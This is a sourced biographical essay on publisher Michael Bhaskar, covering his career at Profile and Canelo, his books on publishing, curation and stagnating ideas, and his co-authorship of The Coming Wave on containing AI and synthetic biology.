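# Michael Bhaskar: publisher, author and co-writer of The Coming Wave

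## Education and publishing career, from Oxford to Canelo

Michael Bhaskar is a British writer and publisher who co-wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023), a bestseller on the risks of AI and synthetic biology, with the British entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. He spent most of his career in the book trade, where he had worked for 18 years when the book came out. He has also worked at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Suleyman co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014, and at Microsoft AI, the division that Microsoft created for Suleyman in 2024 to run its consumer AI products. Suleyman was still its chief executive in December 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*).

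### Oxford and a literary agency

Much of what is publicly known about Bhaskar before 2015 comes from his own interviews and a CV, *Michael Bhaskar*, which he wrote around the end of 2015 for the publishing centre at Oxford Brookes University, where he holds a visiting research post. The CV reads as promotional. Trade journalists named the same employers at the time, but Bhaskar is the only source for most of the achievements it lists.

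He grew up outside Norwich, went to the Hewett School there, and read English Language and Literature at St Edmund Hall, Oxford, from 2002 to 2005. In his CV he lists a distinction in Moderations (the first-year exams), a college scholarship and the university's Gibbs Prize in English. He graduated with an upper second. In the podcast interview *Special Guest*, he told Epp (2021) that this was a disappointment because he had meant to become an academic. The result depended almost entirely on seven three-hour exams at the end of the course. He had used the freedom of the course to read Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida, skipping every lecture in his second year, and he told Epp that he "sort of spent years just trying to do literary theory". He returned to theory in *The Content Machine* (2013), which sets out his account of what publishing is.

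Bhaskar turned to publishing as a fallback. He said in BookMachine's *5 Questions for Michael Bhaskar* that he realised in his last term that he needed a job and sent out some letters. The London literary agency Rogers, Coleridge and White had someone going on maternity leave and took him on as an assistant. He worked there in two spells between August 2005 and May 2007, with some travelling in between. Literary agencies sell authors' work to publishers for a commission, so he saw the trade from the authors' side. He drafted and processed contracts, cleared copyright permissions and read unsolicited manuscripts. One of the agency's founders was Deborah Rogers, who represented Kazuo Ishiguro and Ian McEwan. Bhaskar told Epp that he learned mostly by overhearing people negotiate on the phone, and that he was shocked by how much more contacts counted than knowledge.

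He also concluded that the business was "addicted to newness" in its books but not at all in its methods. He says he moved into digital publishing as a conscious reaction to that.

### Ebooks at Pan Macmillan and Profile

In June 2007 Bhaskar became digital editor at Pan Macmillan, a large London publisher. Amazon released the first Kindle in the United States that November. He recalls that at least four in five people in publishing would then have said that nobody would ever read a digital book. His job was to set up an ebook programme, which meant commissioning and scheduling the files and dealing with retailers. In his CV he calls the programme the most profitable in the UK at launch. A conference biography from Publishing Next adds a Facebook app, several iPhone apps and posts for a blog called The Digitalist. In *Michael Bhaskar keynote speaker*, a speakers' bureau also credits him with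 the first ebooks on the iPhone and the first choose-your-own-adventure app. These claims are promotional and come with no title, date or outside source.

Profile Books, a London independent, hired Bhaskar as digital publishing director in January 2010, and he stayed for five years. Much of his job was the practical work of selling the list as ebooks, which required a clean file for every book, somewhere to store it, terms with each online shop, a price, and a check for garbled text. He says he set up this system within several months, including a digital asset distributor, the service that holds a publisher's files and passes them on to retailers. He was also responsible for the digital side's profit and loss, advised the board on strategy, arranged projects with organisations such as *The Economist*, *New Scientist* and the Wellcome Trust, and introduced digital methods in the rest of the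 company, from its websites to its publicity.

He sums up the result in the CV as growth in digital revenue "from close to zero to seven figures". That means at least £1 million, presumably per year, though he does not specify. Amazon opened its British Kindle store in August 2010, seven months after he arrived, and ebook sales then took off across the trade. The figure is therefore quite believable, but we can't tell from it how much of the growth was due to him and how much any competent publisher would have had. He was still proud of it. When Cox (2015), in *5 Questions for Michael Bhaskar of Canelo*, asked which recent projects had excited him, he began with the systems: "Not the most exciting, but operationally the most important."

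The apps and games got more attention. Profile published an interactive *Frankenstein* and was involved in *80 Days*, a game by the studio inkle, based on Jules Verne's novel, in which the player chooses a route around the world. Bhaskar told Cox that he had felt privileged to be "along for the ride" with a spectacular team. In a 2016 talk to Oxford publishing students, written up by Uswak in *Why publishers must know their raison d’être for effective digital strategy*, he attributed the success of *80 Days* to the company trusting that team and not designing by committee. He also said that people regard an app at £4.99 or £9.99 roughly as they would a £100 cup of coffee, so a publisher has to price low and commit fully or not bother.

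His clearest editorial work at Profile was Ideas in Profile, a series of short introductions to big subjects, which he founded and edited. It grew out of his having watched "enhanced ebooks" (ebooks with added audio, video and pictures) fail twice. His essay for The Literary Platform, *The Enhanced Ebook Schtick and Ideas in Profile* (2014), recalls his early enthusiasm for the format. The first wave, from about 2007, failed because the files were fiddly, the devices were poor and readers would not pay £2 extra for material they expected to find free online. The iPad set off a second wave, which failed because of the costs. None of the publishers he had spoken to could report an unmitigated success.

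Ideas in Profile made animation part of the ebook rather than an extra. Cognitive, the firm behind the popular RSA Animate lecture films, drew illustrations for each book, and these were animated in the ebook edition. The first title, *Politics* by the political theorist David Runciman, appeared in June 2014 at £8.99 in paperback and £4.99 as an ebook. Design Week's *Animating the big subjects* confirms the prices and the partnership. It calls the series "very much a digital-first exercise", but Bhaskar insisted that these were simply books, each made to suit its format. The series later added more authors, and Profile Books' *Ideas in Profile* includes Roger Scruton on conservatism and Simon Blackburn on truth.

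By this time he regularly spoke at conferences. His own record of appearances, *Michael Bhaskar Talks etc*, lists Goa, Kuala Lumpur, Cape Town and Mexico City. It also lists a British Council award for young creative entrepreneurs in 2011 and his selection as one of *The Bookseller*'s "Rising Stars" in 2012. He kept a public list of hundreds of digital publishing start-ups, and told Epp that "the failure rate was shockingly high".

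He started one regardless. According to his CV, he left Profile in January 2015, and *The Bookseller* was already describing him as Profile's former digital publisher that July. *Michael Bhaskar, author of The Content Machine, defines publishing* (Carney and Pérez, 2018), a London College of Communication report of a talk he gave to students, still calls him Profile's digital publishing director, but that job title was three years out of date.

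### Canelo

His partners were Iain Millar and Nick Barreto, who had both worked at the London publisher Quercus. The three registered the company on 19 December 2014, according to the copy of the company register in kompany's *Canelo Digital Publishing Limited*, and announced it the next month. TeleRead reported that they planned to publish thrillers, romances, sagas and quirky biography as ebooks, as apps and on the web, with a target of 100 to 150 titles in the first year. By July, Canelo had signed only 30 titles and was about to release its first three, as The Bookseller reported in *Canelo reveals first signings* (2015). According to Bhaskar, it published eight books in the first six months. In *One Year On* (2016), Canelo claimed five "category Kindle No.1s", meaning first place in Amazon's genre lists, not its overall chart.

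Canelo's contract set it apart from other publishers. Publishing Perspectives' *New Publisher Canelo Offers UK Authors Strong Incentives* (2015) gave the terms. Canelo paid no advance, the sum a publisher normally pays up front and recovers from the author's royalties. Its royalties started at 50% and rose to 60%, when large publishers typically paid authors 25% of ebook receipts. It licensed books for five years, while publishers commonly kept the rights for the whole term of copyright.

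This moves risk from the publisher to the author. A firm that pays no advances can start with very little cash, and it loses little on a book that flops, while the book's author gets nothing for the work. If a book succeeds, its author earns perhaps double the usual share and can take it elsewhere after five years. That could be a good trade for writers of genre fiction, whose advances were often small, but it would be a poor one for somebody who needed money to live on while writing.

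In the 2021 interview with Epp, Bhaskar said that in the early years Canelo's founders took care not to sound like a technology company, although they sold only ebooks, because they knew that "everyone in publishing hated that". He had expected agents to refuse them good books, but they didn't. Selling enough copies was harder, and so was managing people, which he admits he had given too little thought. Until 2020 the company took almost no outside investment and grew from its own sales. By April 2021 it had 18 employees. Between 2017 and 2019, Bhaskar was also a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind.

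Canelo started as a digital-only publisher but soon moved into print, releasing its first printed books in 2018. It later launched a print imprint, Canelo Crime, with eight paperbacks, which My Weekly's *Eight New Crime Titles Launch Canelo Crime Imprint* lists at £8.99 each. The Bookseller published the best independent figure for the company's size in 2021. Nielsen BookScan, which collects sales data from British shops, had counted 907,816 Canelo paperbacks sold for just under £2 million, excluding the lockdown periods. The average was about £2.20 a copy, so many must have been sold at steep discounts. This low average matters to Canelo's later claim, in *The Company*, that it is among the ten largest UK fiction publishers "by volume", because that measure favours publishers that sell cheap books in quantity.

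Canelo did grow. It bought Hera Books, another digital publisher of commercial fiction, in 2021, opened a history list, and gained an American imprint through a partner in 2022. "Print is now core to everything we do," Millar told Shelf Awareness for *Readerlink's Printers Row to Launch Canelo U.S* (2022). Bhaskar had spent 14 years promoting ebooks to the book trade, but by then he was praising "the enduring power and appeal of print in a digital world".

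### Leaving the company, and the sale

In November 2023, two months after *The Coming Wave* appeared, The Bookseller reported that Bhaskar would give up his executive role in January 2024 to write and do research on AI full time. He would stay on the board as a non-executive director. The report put Canelo's turnover at nearly £5 million and noted two nominations for Independent Publisher of the Year at the British Book Awards. The figure of more than 20 million books sold comes from Bhaskar himself. Outsiders cannot easily check it because BookScan does not count ebooks and Amazon does not publish its ebook sales.

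In his tribute, Millar credited Bhaskar above all with a legacy of "authorial talent", and with a long-term plan, drawn up in the preceding months, that included a rebuilt company structure and a push into non-fiction. He said the two had first discussed the principles of the business over games of pool.

Ten months after Bhaskar stepped back, Canelo (2024) announced on 4 November that DK, the illustrated-book publisher owned by Penguin Random House, had acquired the group, which then had 22 employees. DK did not disclose the price. Its chief executive, Paul Kelly, wanted a way into adult fiction. A week later he said that Canelo would keep its model of high royalties and no advances but that the rest of DK would not adopt it, as The Bookseller reported in *DK to ring-fence Canelo's no advance, higher royalties for authors model*. The same report gives the royalty as "up to 50%", whereas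 50% had been the starting rate in 2015. The terms may have tightened, or the figure may have come to cover more print sales, where royalties are usually lower. Bhaskar had said a year earlier that Canelo's rates were the best of any publisher he knew.

He does not seem to have kept a role after the sale. kompany's copy of the register, dated between December 2023 and December 2024, still lists him as a director, as one would expect of a non-executive. But both the companies' announcement and The Bookseller's *Independent publisher The Canelo Group acquired by DK* mention him only as one of the three founders, and quote Millar as managing director. A later biography, MIX Conference's *Michael Bhaskar*, describes him as working on strategy and communications at Microsoft AI and calls Canelo a company he co-founded. Only Oxford Brookes University's staff profile, *Michael Bhaskar*, suggests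 otherwise. It lists him as Canelo's publishing director from January 2015 to the "Present", but this text comes from the old CV, which nobody has updated. DK and Canelo did not mention his board seat when they announced the deal, so it is uncertain when he gave it up.

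## The books he wrote alone

Bhaskar published three books without a co-author before *The Coming Wave*, and they are the best evidence of his own views. *The Content Machine* (2013) is an academic study of publishing, while *Curation* (2016) and *Human Frontiers* (2021) are for general readers.

### What a publisher does

In 2010, the year he joined Profile, Bhaskar began asking himself what publishing is. The traditional answer is making something public, but he told the students in Carney and Pérez's report that a publisher in the digital era had to do much more than that. By then, anyone with an internet connection could make something public. In Anthem Press' *Interview with Michael Bhaskar, author of “The Content Machine”* (2014), he said that the existing definitions and histories of publishing contradict each other, and that publishing had no theory, though literature and the media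 had plenty.

The practical worry behind the book was disintermediation, in which authors and readers deal with each other directly, bypassing the firms between them. In *The Digital Challenge*, an extract from the book, Bhaskar (2014) argued that many publishers were wrong to assume the world would always want them, and discussed older book trades, beginning with papyrus workers and scribes. He thought society would always need publishing, but that the companies then doing it might not survive.

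His theory is that publishing consists of filtering, framing and amplification. Filtering means choosing which works to publish. Framing means presenting them, and it covers both the format (a printed book, a CD, a file) and the expectations people bring to it, which depend on things like the cover and the publisher's name. Amplification means getting a work to more people than would otherwise have come across it. In *Filtering, Framing, Amplifying*, a short restatement of the theory, Bhaskar (2014) argued that all three have been constant since Gutenberg, although what they involve in practice has changed almost completely.

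The publication of a novel illustrates the change. In the print era, paper and presswork cost so much that a novel's existence depended largely on whether a publisher chose it. Its frame was the bound volume, which mattered mainly because it could carry the text to readers, and until the 1980s publishers had almost exclusive control of this means of distribution. Printing amplified the novel, but as books became common, the publisher also had to win reviews and space in bookshops.

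The author can upload the same novel to Amazon without a publisher, so a publisher who picks it is distinguishing it from everything else on the site rather than bringing it into existence. Since every author has access to the same kind of file and sales page, framing now depends mostly on design, reputation and what people say about the book. The Amazon listing doesn't amplify the book if nobody looks at it. Bhaskar thought publicity and marketing had become so important to publishers because shelf space is now unlimited and attention is scarce.

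I think amplification is the most useful of the three ideas because it gives publishers a hard test to pass.

A publisher earns its share of the money only if the book reaches more people than the author could have reached alone. This applied especially to Canelo, which sold its ebooks through shops open to any self-published author. Bhaskar (2019) made the same argument about the whole trade in *Are Publishers Worth it?*. He counted 23 publishers with revenues over $1 billion and warned of a slow disaster if they could not prove their worth.

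The obvious objection is that the theory is too broad. A blogger who picks a poem, lays it out and sends it to 5,000 subscribers has filtered, framed and amplified it, and so counts as a publisher. Bhaskar would probably accept this, since he started from the fact that anyone can now be a publisher. But if the theory describes an activity anyone can do, a publishing house still has to work out what it can do that the blogger can't.

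Anthem Press, which published *The Content Machine*, quotes only favourable reviews on its page for the book. In the most substantial, from the *Journal of Electronic Publishing*, Aaron McCollough found Bhaskar's treatment of familiar problems "refreshingly well-reasoned". The book also won bronze in the Social Sciences (Adult Nonfiction) category of Foreword Reviews' 2013 awards.

### Choosing when there is too much

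*Curation* grew out of the idea of filtering. In his 2014 article, Bhaskar had already described publishers' move from producing to choosing as part of a wider economic shift. He had also noticed at conferences that everything was suddenly "curated". In a BookMachine interview about *Curation* (2016), he said he had first thought this was posturing, "a word for art school grads", but later decided there was a powerful idea in it.

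He defines curation as selecting and arranging to add value. Producing more goods is worth a lot when they are scarce, but in a saturated market, helping people find the right one is worth more. Books are his favourite example. Publishers bring out about a million new titles in English each year, not counting self-published books without an ISBN (the trade's standard identifying number). Somebody who reads a book a week would need more than 19,000 years to finish one year's output, so a good recommendation helps them much more than another title would.

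Bhaskar told the podcast behind BookMachine's *The business of books* (2016) that curation is a business model, though usually within a larger one. Netflix's business is supplying films, but its customers could not use such a large catalogue unless the company selected and arranged films for them. Search works well for people who know what they want. For everyone else, he proposed using algorithms to manage the huge catalogues and people to supply what is interesting and unexpected.

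Some of his numbers are loose. He said that the average American receives 175 newspapers' worth of information a day, while a medieval peasant got the equivalent of one *Sunday Times* in a lifetime. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the peasant's figure.

Amazon is also an awkward example of selection overtaking production as the source of value. Little, Brown, the group that includes the book's publisher, Piatkus, says curation powered the growth of Apple, Netflix and Amazon. But two years earlier, Bhaskar had used Amazon as the example of unlimited stock. Amazon needs curation because its range is enormous, but that range is also much of the reason people shop there.

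Museum curators had a different complaint, that people were using the word so loosely that it meant nothing. *Curating and the End of the Professions* (McTavish, 2017) collects their protests, most of which predate Bhaskar's book. Harold Koda, a former curator of the Costume Institute at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, listed his degree and previous posts and contrasted them with clicking on pictures he liked. When the gallery owner Pete Martin asked curators what their most important function was, none of them said selecting, which is awkward for Bhaskar because selecting is half of his definition.

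Bhaskar thought the art world was being self-regarding, and that people can gain expertise without credentials. His example is a blues fan with an amateur blog who has probably spent as long listening to Mississippi Delta music as a museum curator has on their subject. The comparison is fair as far as knowledge goes, but a museum curator also looks after objects, researches them and builds exhibitions, and making playlists involves little of that.

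McTavish, who teaches museum theory at the University of Alberta, doesn't simply side with the curators. She thinks chefs and DJs took up the word because work had become insecure, and because it let them claim a personal judgement that machines lacked. She criticises Bhaskar more sharply for what he leaves out. One of his success stories is the Huffington Post, which gathered news from elsewhere and drew millions of readers, but she objects that he doesn't consider copyright, fair pay for writers, fake news, or the effect of showing people only what they were already looking for. Pay is the most serious omission. If value moves from making things to choosing them, income will presumably move too, and the people who make things will still need to earn a living.

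He turned to writers' incomes soon afterwards. Big Think's author page, *Michael Bhaskar*, names him as lead author of *Literature in the 21st Century* (2017), a report for Arts Council England, the country's public arts funder. The report found that print sales of literary fiction had fallen well below their mid-2000s level and that few writers of such books could live on sales alone. He also co-edited the *Oxford Handbook of Publishing* (2019) with Angus Phillips, the director of the Oxford Brookes publishing centre, who had earlier endorsed *The Content Machine*.

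### Are big ideas getting harder to find?

In *Human Frontiers*, Bhaskar turned from writing about the book trade to asking why world-changing ideas seemed to be arriving more slowly. Penguin Random House's *Human Frontiers* dates the slowdown from the 1970s. The economist Tyler Cowen had called its economic side the "Great Stagnation". Bhaskar noticed that technologists, anthropologists and philosophers were making similar complaints about their own fields, and set out to combine them into one argument.

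Bhaskar defines a big idea as one that moves the frontier of what people can do, know or create. He thinks citations can roughly identify these ideas. Researchers can use them to estimate the influence of every patent and take the top 1% or 5%. He treats such influence as necessary but not sufficient, because a big idea also shocks people, as natural selection did. But citations take years to build up, so recent ideas will tend to look smaller than old ones.

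Bhaskar describes three stages in the life of an idea. In conception, somebody combines existing ideas in a new way. In execution, somebody gives the combination a form, such as a paper or a prototype. To become a big idea, it must then reach purchase, in the sense of grip, which means that people widely accept it or put it to use.

In *Michael Bhaskar on Big Ideas and the Great Stagnation*, a long Hear This Idea podcast interview about the book, Bhaskar uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as his example. The conception goes back at least to the Enlightenment, and for some 250 years universal rights mainly concerned philosophers and activists. The execution came after the Second World War, when a United Nations committee under Eleanor Roosevelt drew on legal, philosophical and religious traditions from around the world and argued its way to a single text. Purchase came when the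 UN adopted the declaration in 1948 (Bhaskar says 1947), only a few years after the concentration camps.

Nuclear power went through the stages even faster. Physicists worked out the structure of the atom around 1911 and the idea of a chain reaction in 1933. The first atomic bomb test followed in 1945, and by the mid-1950s there were nuclear power stations. Nuclear fusion has stalled at the execution stage. Scientists have understood the principle for decades, but nobody has built a working power plant. According to figures the podcast's hosts quoted from the book, the US government has spent about $500 million a year, in today's money, on fusion since 1953, and total American spending on energy research is lower than spending on pet food.

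The best numbers for his thesis come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers behind it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace but came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 94%. The economists also found falling productivity in agricultural and medical research. Bhaskar was already well into his research when the paper came out, and welcomed it as a fully worked-out example of what he was describing.

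This is strong evidence that progress now takes more effort, but not that there is less of it, and in chips there plainly wasn't less. Bhaskar relies on other facts to argue that progress has actually slowed. Economic growth and productivity growth in the richest countries are lower than in the middle of the 20th century. He also points out that an invention that opens up a new field requires a new patent class, and the rate at which new classes appear has been flat or has perhaps dipped slightly. That looks more like a plateau than a decline, though even a plateau is surprising when there are so many more researchers, all with far better tools.

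Bhaskar puts the causes into two groups. The first group comes from the state of knowledge itself. People tend to find the easier ideas first, and each discovery adds to what the next researcher has to learn. He estimates that a scientist now needs almost 15 years of work to apply credibly for a major grant, and by then most have specialised too narrowly to develop a theory on the scale of natural selection.

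The other causes are social. Universities hire on citations, which favour established topics, and companies want a safe return. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, gave its scientists great freedom and produced the transistor and information theory. The world economy has grown many times over since the 1940s, but Bhaskar thinks there are about as many such laboratories now as there were then. He mentions that Bell had a monopoly on American telephones, which must have made it much easier to give scientists that freedom.

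### The case against stagnation

Some critics reject the notion of easy ideas, because relativity was hardly easy before Einstein thought of it. Bhaskar knows the objection, but thinks that at some level easier ideas must come first. He borrows a comparison from Jones, who likens researchers to people fishing in a lake. Once they have caught the easy fish, they need better rods to catch the rest.

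The physicist David Deutsch holds that human understanding can grow without any natural limit, while Bhaskar suspects that our brains, with their poor senses and weak working memory, can't grasp everything. One of the podcast's hosts took Deutsch's side. He said that instruments already make up for our senses and computers for our memory, and that any general-purpose computer can in principle do whatever another can, given enough time and storage. Bhaskar admitted that he didn't hold his view very strongly. His argument doesn't depend on it, since ideas can become harder to find without ever running out.

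Bhaskar also blames stagnation partly on free riding, arguing that people invest too little in new ideas because an inventor receives only a tiny fraction of what an invention is worth to the world. The host had a better objection to this part of the case, which was that the same was surely true a century ago. Bhaskar replied that businesses and universities once had much less to account for and could pay for research without showing a return, whereas now they have to meet narrow targets. This is plausible, but it makes the targets the cause of any change, since free riding was always present.

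His claims about culture have the least evidence. Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* caused an uproar in a Paris theatre in 1913, and Bhaskar can't imagine any new music doing so today. He says most current music could have existed 20 years ago. He may be right, but he has no figures for culture comparable to those for research productivity, and people often fail to recognise an important new style while it is forming. He also concedes that digital technology has boomed throughout the period.

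In a short 2021 review, Publishers Weekly called *Human Frontiers* "meandering and alarmist" but acknowledged Bhaskar's passion. "Alarmist" is a little odd, because Bhaskar ultimately expected the stagnation to end.

### What he expected from AI

In his five-point summary of *Human Frontiers* for the Next Big Idea Club, Bhaskar forecast that new tools would open "new vistas of ideas" within 20 or 30 years. He considered AI the foremost of these tools, which also included gene editing and nanotechnology. He also expected more ideas because far more countries could now do frontier research. He thought these changes together could cause a "Great Acceleration" even if society stayed hostile to big ideas.

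He expected so much of AI because he thought it could get around the burden of knowledge. In the podcast he described an algorithm that had processed about 3 million papers in materials science, more than any human could read. When researchers gave it only papers from before a past date, it predicted materials that scientists later developed. It also derived the periodic table without being given it. His other main example was DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem that had held biologists up for 50 years. He was also excited by the company's recent work with mathematicians.

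Five years after the book came out, AI was delivering major results in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because a human had posed the question, the proof is better evidence that AI can execute big ideas than that it can conceive them.

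Bhaskar thought some big ideas were dangerous, and gave nuclear weapons as an example. On balance he still wanted more big ideas, because he believed that every stagnant civilisation had eventually collapsed. He offered little support for this sweeping claim in the interview. He admitted that he had no good answer to the problem of managing dangerous ideas, and that in the book he "just didn't even really go there". He had just begun a project on the governance of technology.

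All three books start from a surplus: more texts than anyone can read, more goods than anyone can choose between, more knowledge than any scientist can master. In each, Bhaskar is also interested in what happens after somebody has made something. A book needs amplification and an idea needs purchase before either matters much to the world. AI first appears in *Curation*, where recommendation algorithms are a way of handling the surplus. In 2016 Bhaskar wanted machines to do the bulk sorting and people to provide the surprises. Five years later, after his time at DeepMind, he expected machines to provide some of the surprises too.

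## DeepMind and the writing of The Coming Wave

Bhaskar was a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind from 2017 to 2019, while still running Canelo with his partners. His author page at the publisher Hachette, *Michael Bhaskar*, gives his title and the dates, but neither it nor the MIX Conference's *Michael Bhaskar* describes the work. He may have written for the company, helped its researchers with their writing, or worked on something of his own.

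These biographies don't explain how he came to work with Suleyman either. The two probably met at DeepMind. According to *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Wiblin's 2023 podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Suleyman was head of applied AI there until 2019, when he took a policy job at Google's parent company. After finishing *Human Frontiers*, Bhaskar mentioned that he had begun a project on the governance of technology, very likely *The Coming Wave*.

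### "With Michael Bhaskar"

The title page of Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* reads "Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar". In publishing, "with" usually means that a professional writer helped a better-known person, and the help can range from polishing a draft to writing most of the book. The two men share the copyright, though, and the notice beneath it asserts the moral right of "the authors". But the Library of Congress catalogue entry lists only Suleyman as author.

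The book is in Suleyman's voice throughout. In the first chapter, "I" is the man who co-founded DeepMind in an office on Russell Square and later warned a boardroom of technology executives that "the pitchforks are coming" for them. "We" sometimes means the founders of DeepMind and sometimes the author and his readers, so nothing about Bhaskar can be inferred from it. An AI wrote the prologue as a demonstration.

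Most of the publicity for *The Coming Wave* also presented it as Suleyman's book. The jacket of the British hardback attributes the argument to him and gives Bhaskar a two-sentence biography. The official website calls it a new book "from AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman".

The exception is Bhaskar and Suleyman's *The Coming Wave*, a five-point summary for the Next Big Idea Club. It lists Bhaskar first, introduces the two as co-authors, and uses "we" when making proposals. Bhaskar also reads the audio version. This is the best evidence that he holds the book's views himself and didn't just help Suleyman express them.

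It is harder to tell which ideas came from whom. The summary uses "we" when proposing a "modern Turing test", in which an AI has to make a million dollars on the internet. Suleyman told Wiblin that he had put this test in his articles and tweets as well as the book, so it was probably his. *The Coming Wave* also warns that stagnant societies tend to collapse, a point Bhaskar had made while promoting *Human Frontiers*. He may have brought it to the book, or the two men may have agreed on it.

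The Financial Times journalist Andrew Hill, discussing the newspaper's book award with Five Books, called Suleyman "the main author", who had "worked with" Bhaskar. He added that Suleyman had expected to write a very optimistic book but became more pessimistic as he worked on it. No similar change of mind is on record for Bhaskar.

### Why the technologies are hard to contain

Suleyman and Bhaskar start from the historical observation that almost every important technology since stone tools has become cheaper and easier to use, and so has spread. They call a generation of technologies a wave when it spreads around one with very general uses, such as electricity.

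As a technology spreads, its inventors lose control over what people do with it. *From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), an extract from the third chapter of *The Coming Wave*, gives the example of Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind. He was horrified that most people wanted to play music on it. The makers of early fridges had no idea that their CFC coolants would damage the ozone layer.

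The same chapter defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. The containment problem is the task of keeping this control over powerful technologies as they spread. Containment has few successful precedents. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, and there are international bans on biological and chemical weapons, but the book treats these as "glimmers", according to long extracts a reader posted on LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* page. Each covers a narrow technology, and some apply in only a few countries.

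The coming wave is much broader, consisting mainly of AI and synthetic biology, the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. Suleyman and Bhaskar treat the two as one wave because nearly everything in the human world comes from either intelligence or living things, and people are now learning to engineer both. A more practical reason is that progress in one speeds up the other, as when AI helps researchers discover drugs. The wave also includes robotics and quantum computing, in a supporting role.

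*The Coming Wave* lists four features that make these technologies unusually hard to contain. Their impact is asymmetric, so a few people can do harm far beyond their resources. They improve so quickly, in what the book calls hyper-evolution, that institutions struggle to keep up. They are "omni-use", meaning the same tool serves so many purposes that a government can't easily ban the bad ones and keep the rest. Some are also increasingly autonomous, able to act with little human direction.

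Nobody has much reason to stop, either. Countries compete for power, companies stand to make enormous profits, and scientists by custom publish openly. A laboratory that held back would expect its rivals to carry on.

States would normally impose control, but the wave weakens them too. Citizens accept the state's monopoly on force in return for order and public services. Cyberattacks, disinformation, job losses and accidents would make it harder for governments to provide both, just when people most needed them.

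This leads to what the book calls the dilemma. If the technologies spread freely, somebody will eventually use them to cause a catastrophe, but a government determined to prevent that would have to watch everyone all the time. Giving up the technologies would not solve the problem, because countries are unlikely to agree to it and need benefits such as new medicines and clean energy. Suleyman and Bhaskar hope for a "narrow path" between catastrophe and surveillance, and think it is getting narrower.

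### The case of cheap DNA

DNA synthesis is one of the book's main examples. A synthesiser prints strands of DNA to order. According to the extracts on LibraryThing, a benchtop model costs as little as $25,000, and anyone could use one at home without oversight.

Shortly before the Covid pandemic, Suleyman went to a university seminar on technological risks. A professor there argued that someone with graduate-level training in biology, or enough enthusiasm for studying it online, could soon make a pathogen deadlier and more infectious than any in nature. The professor said that a single person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people".

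The asymmetry here is obvious. A synthesiser is also omni-use, since a medical researcher and an attacker can order strands from the same machine. For hyper-evolution, the book's most striking figure is the cost of sequencing a human genome, which fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022. But the danger comes from writing DNA, and the cost of sequencing, which only reads it, is only indirect evidence about the cost of writing it. Autonomy fits worst, because a synthesiser makes what its user tells it to make, though a virus can spread without further instructions once it is loose.

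The incentives are strong too. The book cites a McKinsey estimate that biological innovation could eventually affect up to 60% of the physical inputs to the economy. So a government could leave the machines unregulated and risk a pandemic, monitor everyone who might own one, or ban them and lose the medicines.

The people at the seminar didn't believe it, objecting that such diseases must be hard to create and that somebody could surely secure the hardware or lock down the databases. Suleyman attributes their reaction to "pessimism aversion", the tendency to look away from frightening possibilities. He admits to it himself, since he went out for pizza with the others afterwards and joined in the chat. But the objections were about facts. Turning printed DNA into a working virus takes laboratory skill, and we can't infer much from the machine's price about how many people have that skill.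 Pessimism aversion explains why an audience might reject the professor's claim, but it doesn't establish that the claim was true.

As a remedy, *The Coming Wave* presents the MIT biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt's plan to delay, detect and defend. Institutions doing dangerous research would have to buy extra insurance, and the law would make them liable for a disaster. They would then pay for a risk that everyone else now bears. Detection means noticing an outbreak early, and defence means that countries have prepared for one. These last two measures seem the most practical part of the example, because they would help even if an attacker ignored every rule.

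### Ten steps

The general plan works outwards from the laboratory to the world. The Bhaskar and Suleyman summary sets out its ten layers, which in plainer words are:

1. Technical safety: engineers build in safeguards, including a reliable off switch.
2. Audits: inspectors check that the safeguards work.
3. Choke points: governments use bottlenecks in the supply chain to buy time.
4. Makers: critics of technology help to build it, instead of only commenting.
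5. Businesses: companies change their incentives so that they have less reason to race.
6. Governments: states license and monitor the technology.
7. Treaties: countries agree on common limits, and perhaps found new global institutions.
8. Culture: technologists learn to be more cautious.
9. Movements: the public demands change.
10. Coherence: all these measures support each other.

The early steps are fairly concrete. One example is export controls on advanced chips, a choke point the United States was already using against China. The tenth step is less concrete, and is more a hope than a measure.

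Suleyman's own experience casts doubt on the fifth. He told Wiblin that he had spent much of his decade at DeepMind trying to bring in outside oversight, and that "naturally, power doesn't want that". He and his colleagues took two years to set up an ethics board for Google with nine independent members, who had no power to block anything. It collapsed within a week of being announced, after a campaign against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her remarks about gay and transgender people.

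The Coming Wave also proposes banning open-source release of the most powerful AI models, because nobody can recall a model once its files are public. In the same interview, Suleyman said he meant future generations of models and was glad Meta had released Llama 2, its leading open model at the time. He conceded that he had "a total conflict of interest" but thought he was right anyway. He was then running Inflection AI, a chatbot company that had raised more than a billion dollars and would have gained from a ban on free competitors. Bhaskar took no part in the interview.

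### Publication and reviews

Crown published the book in the United States on 5 September 2023, according to BookBrowse's *Summary and Reviews of The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, and the Bodley Head published the British hardback two days later. The Portobello Bookshop's *The Coming Wave* records that it made the *Sunday Times* and *New York Times* bestseller lists that month. It was also shortlisted for the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year. The 2025 paperback has a new afterword and a calmer subtitle, "AI, Power and Our Future", which replaced "The 21st Century's Greatest Dilemma".

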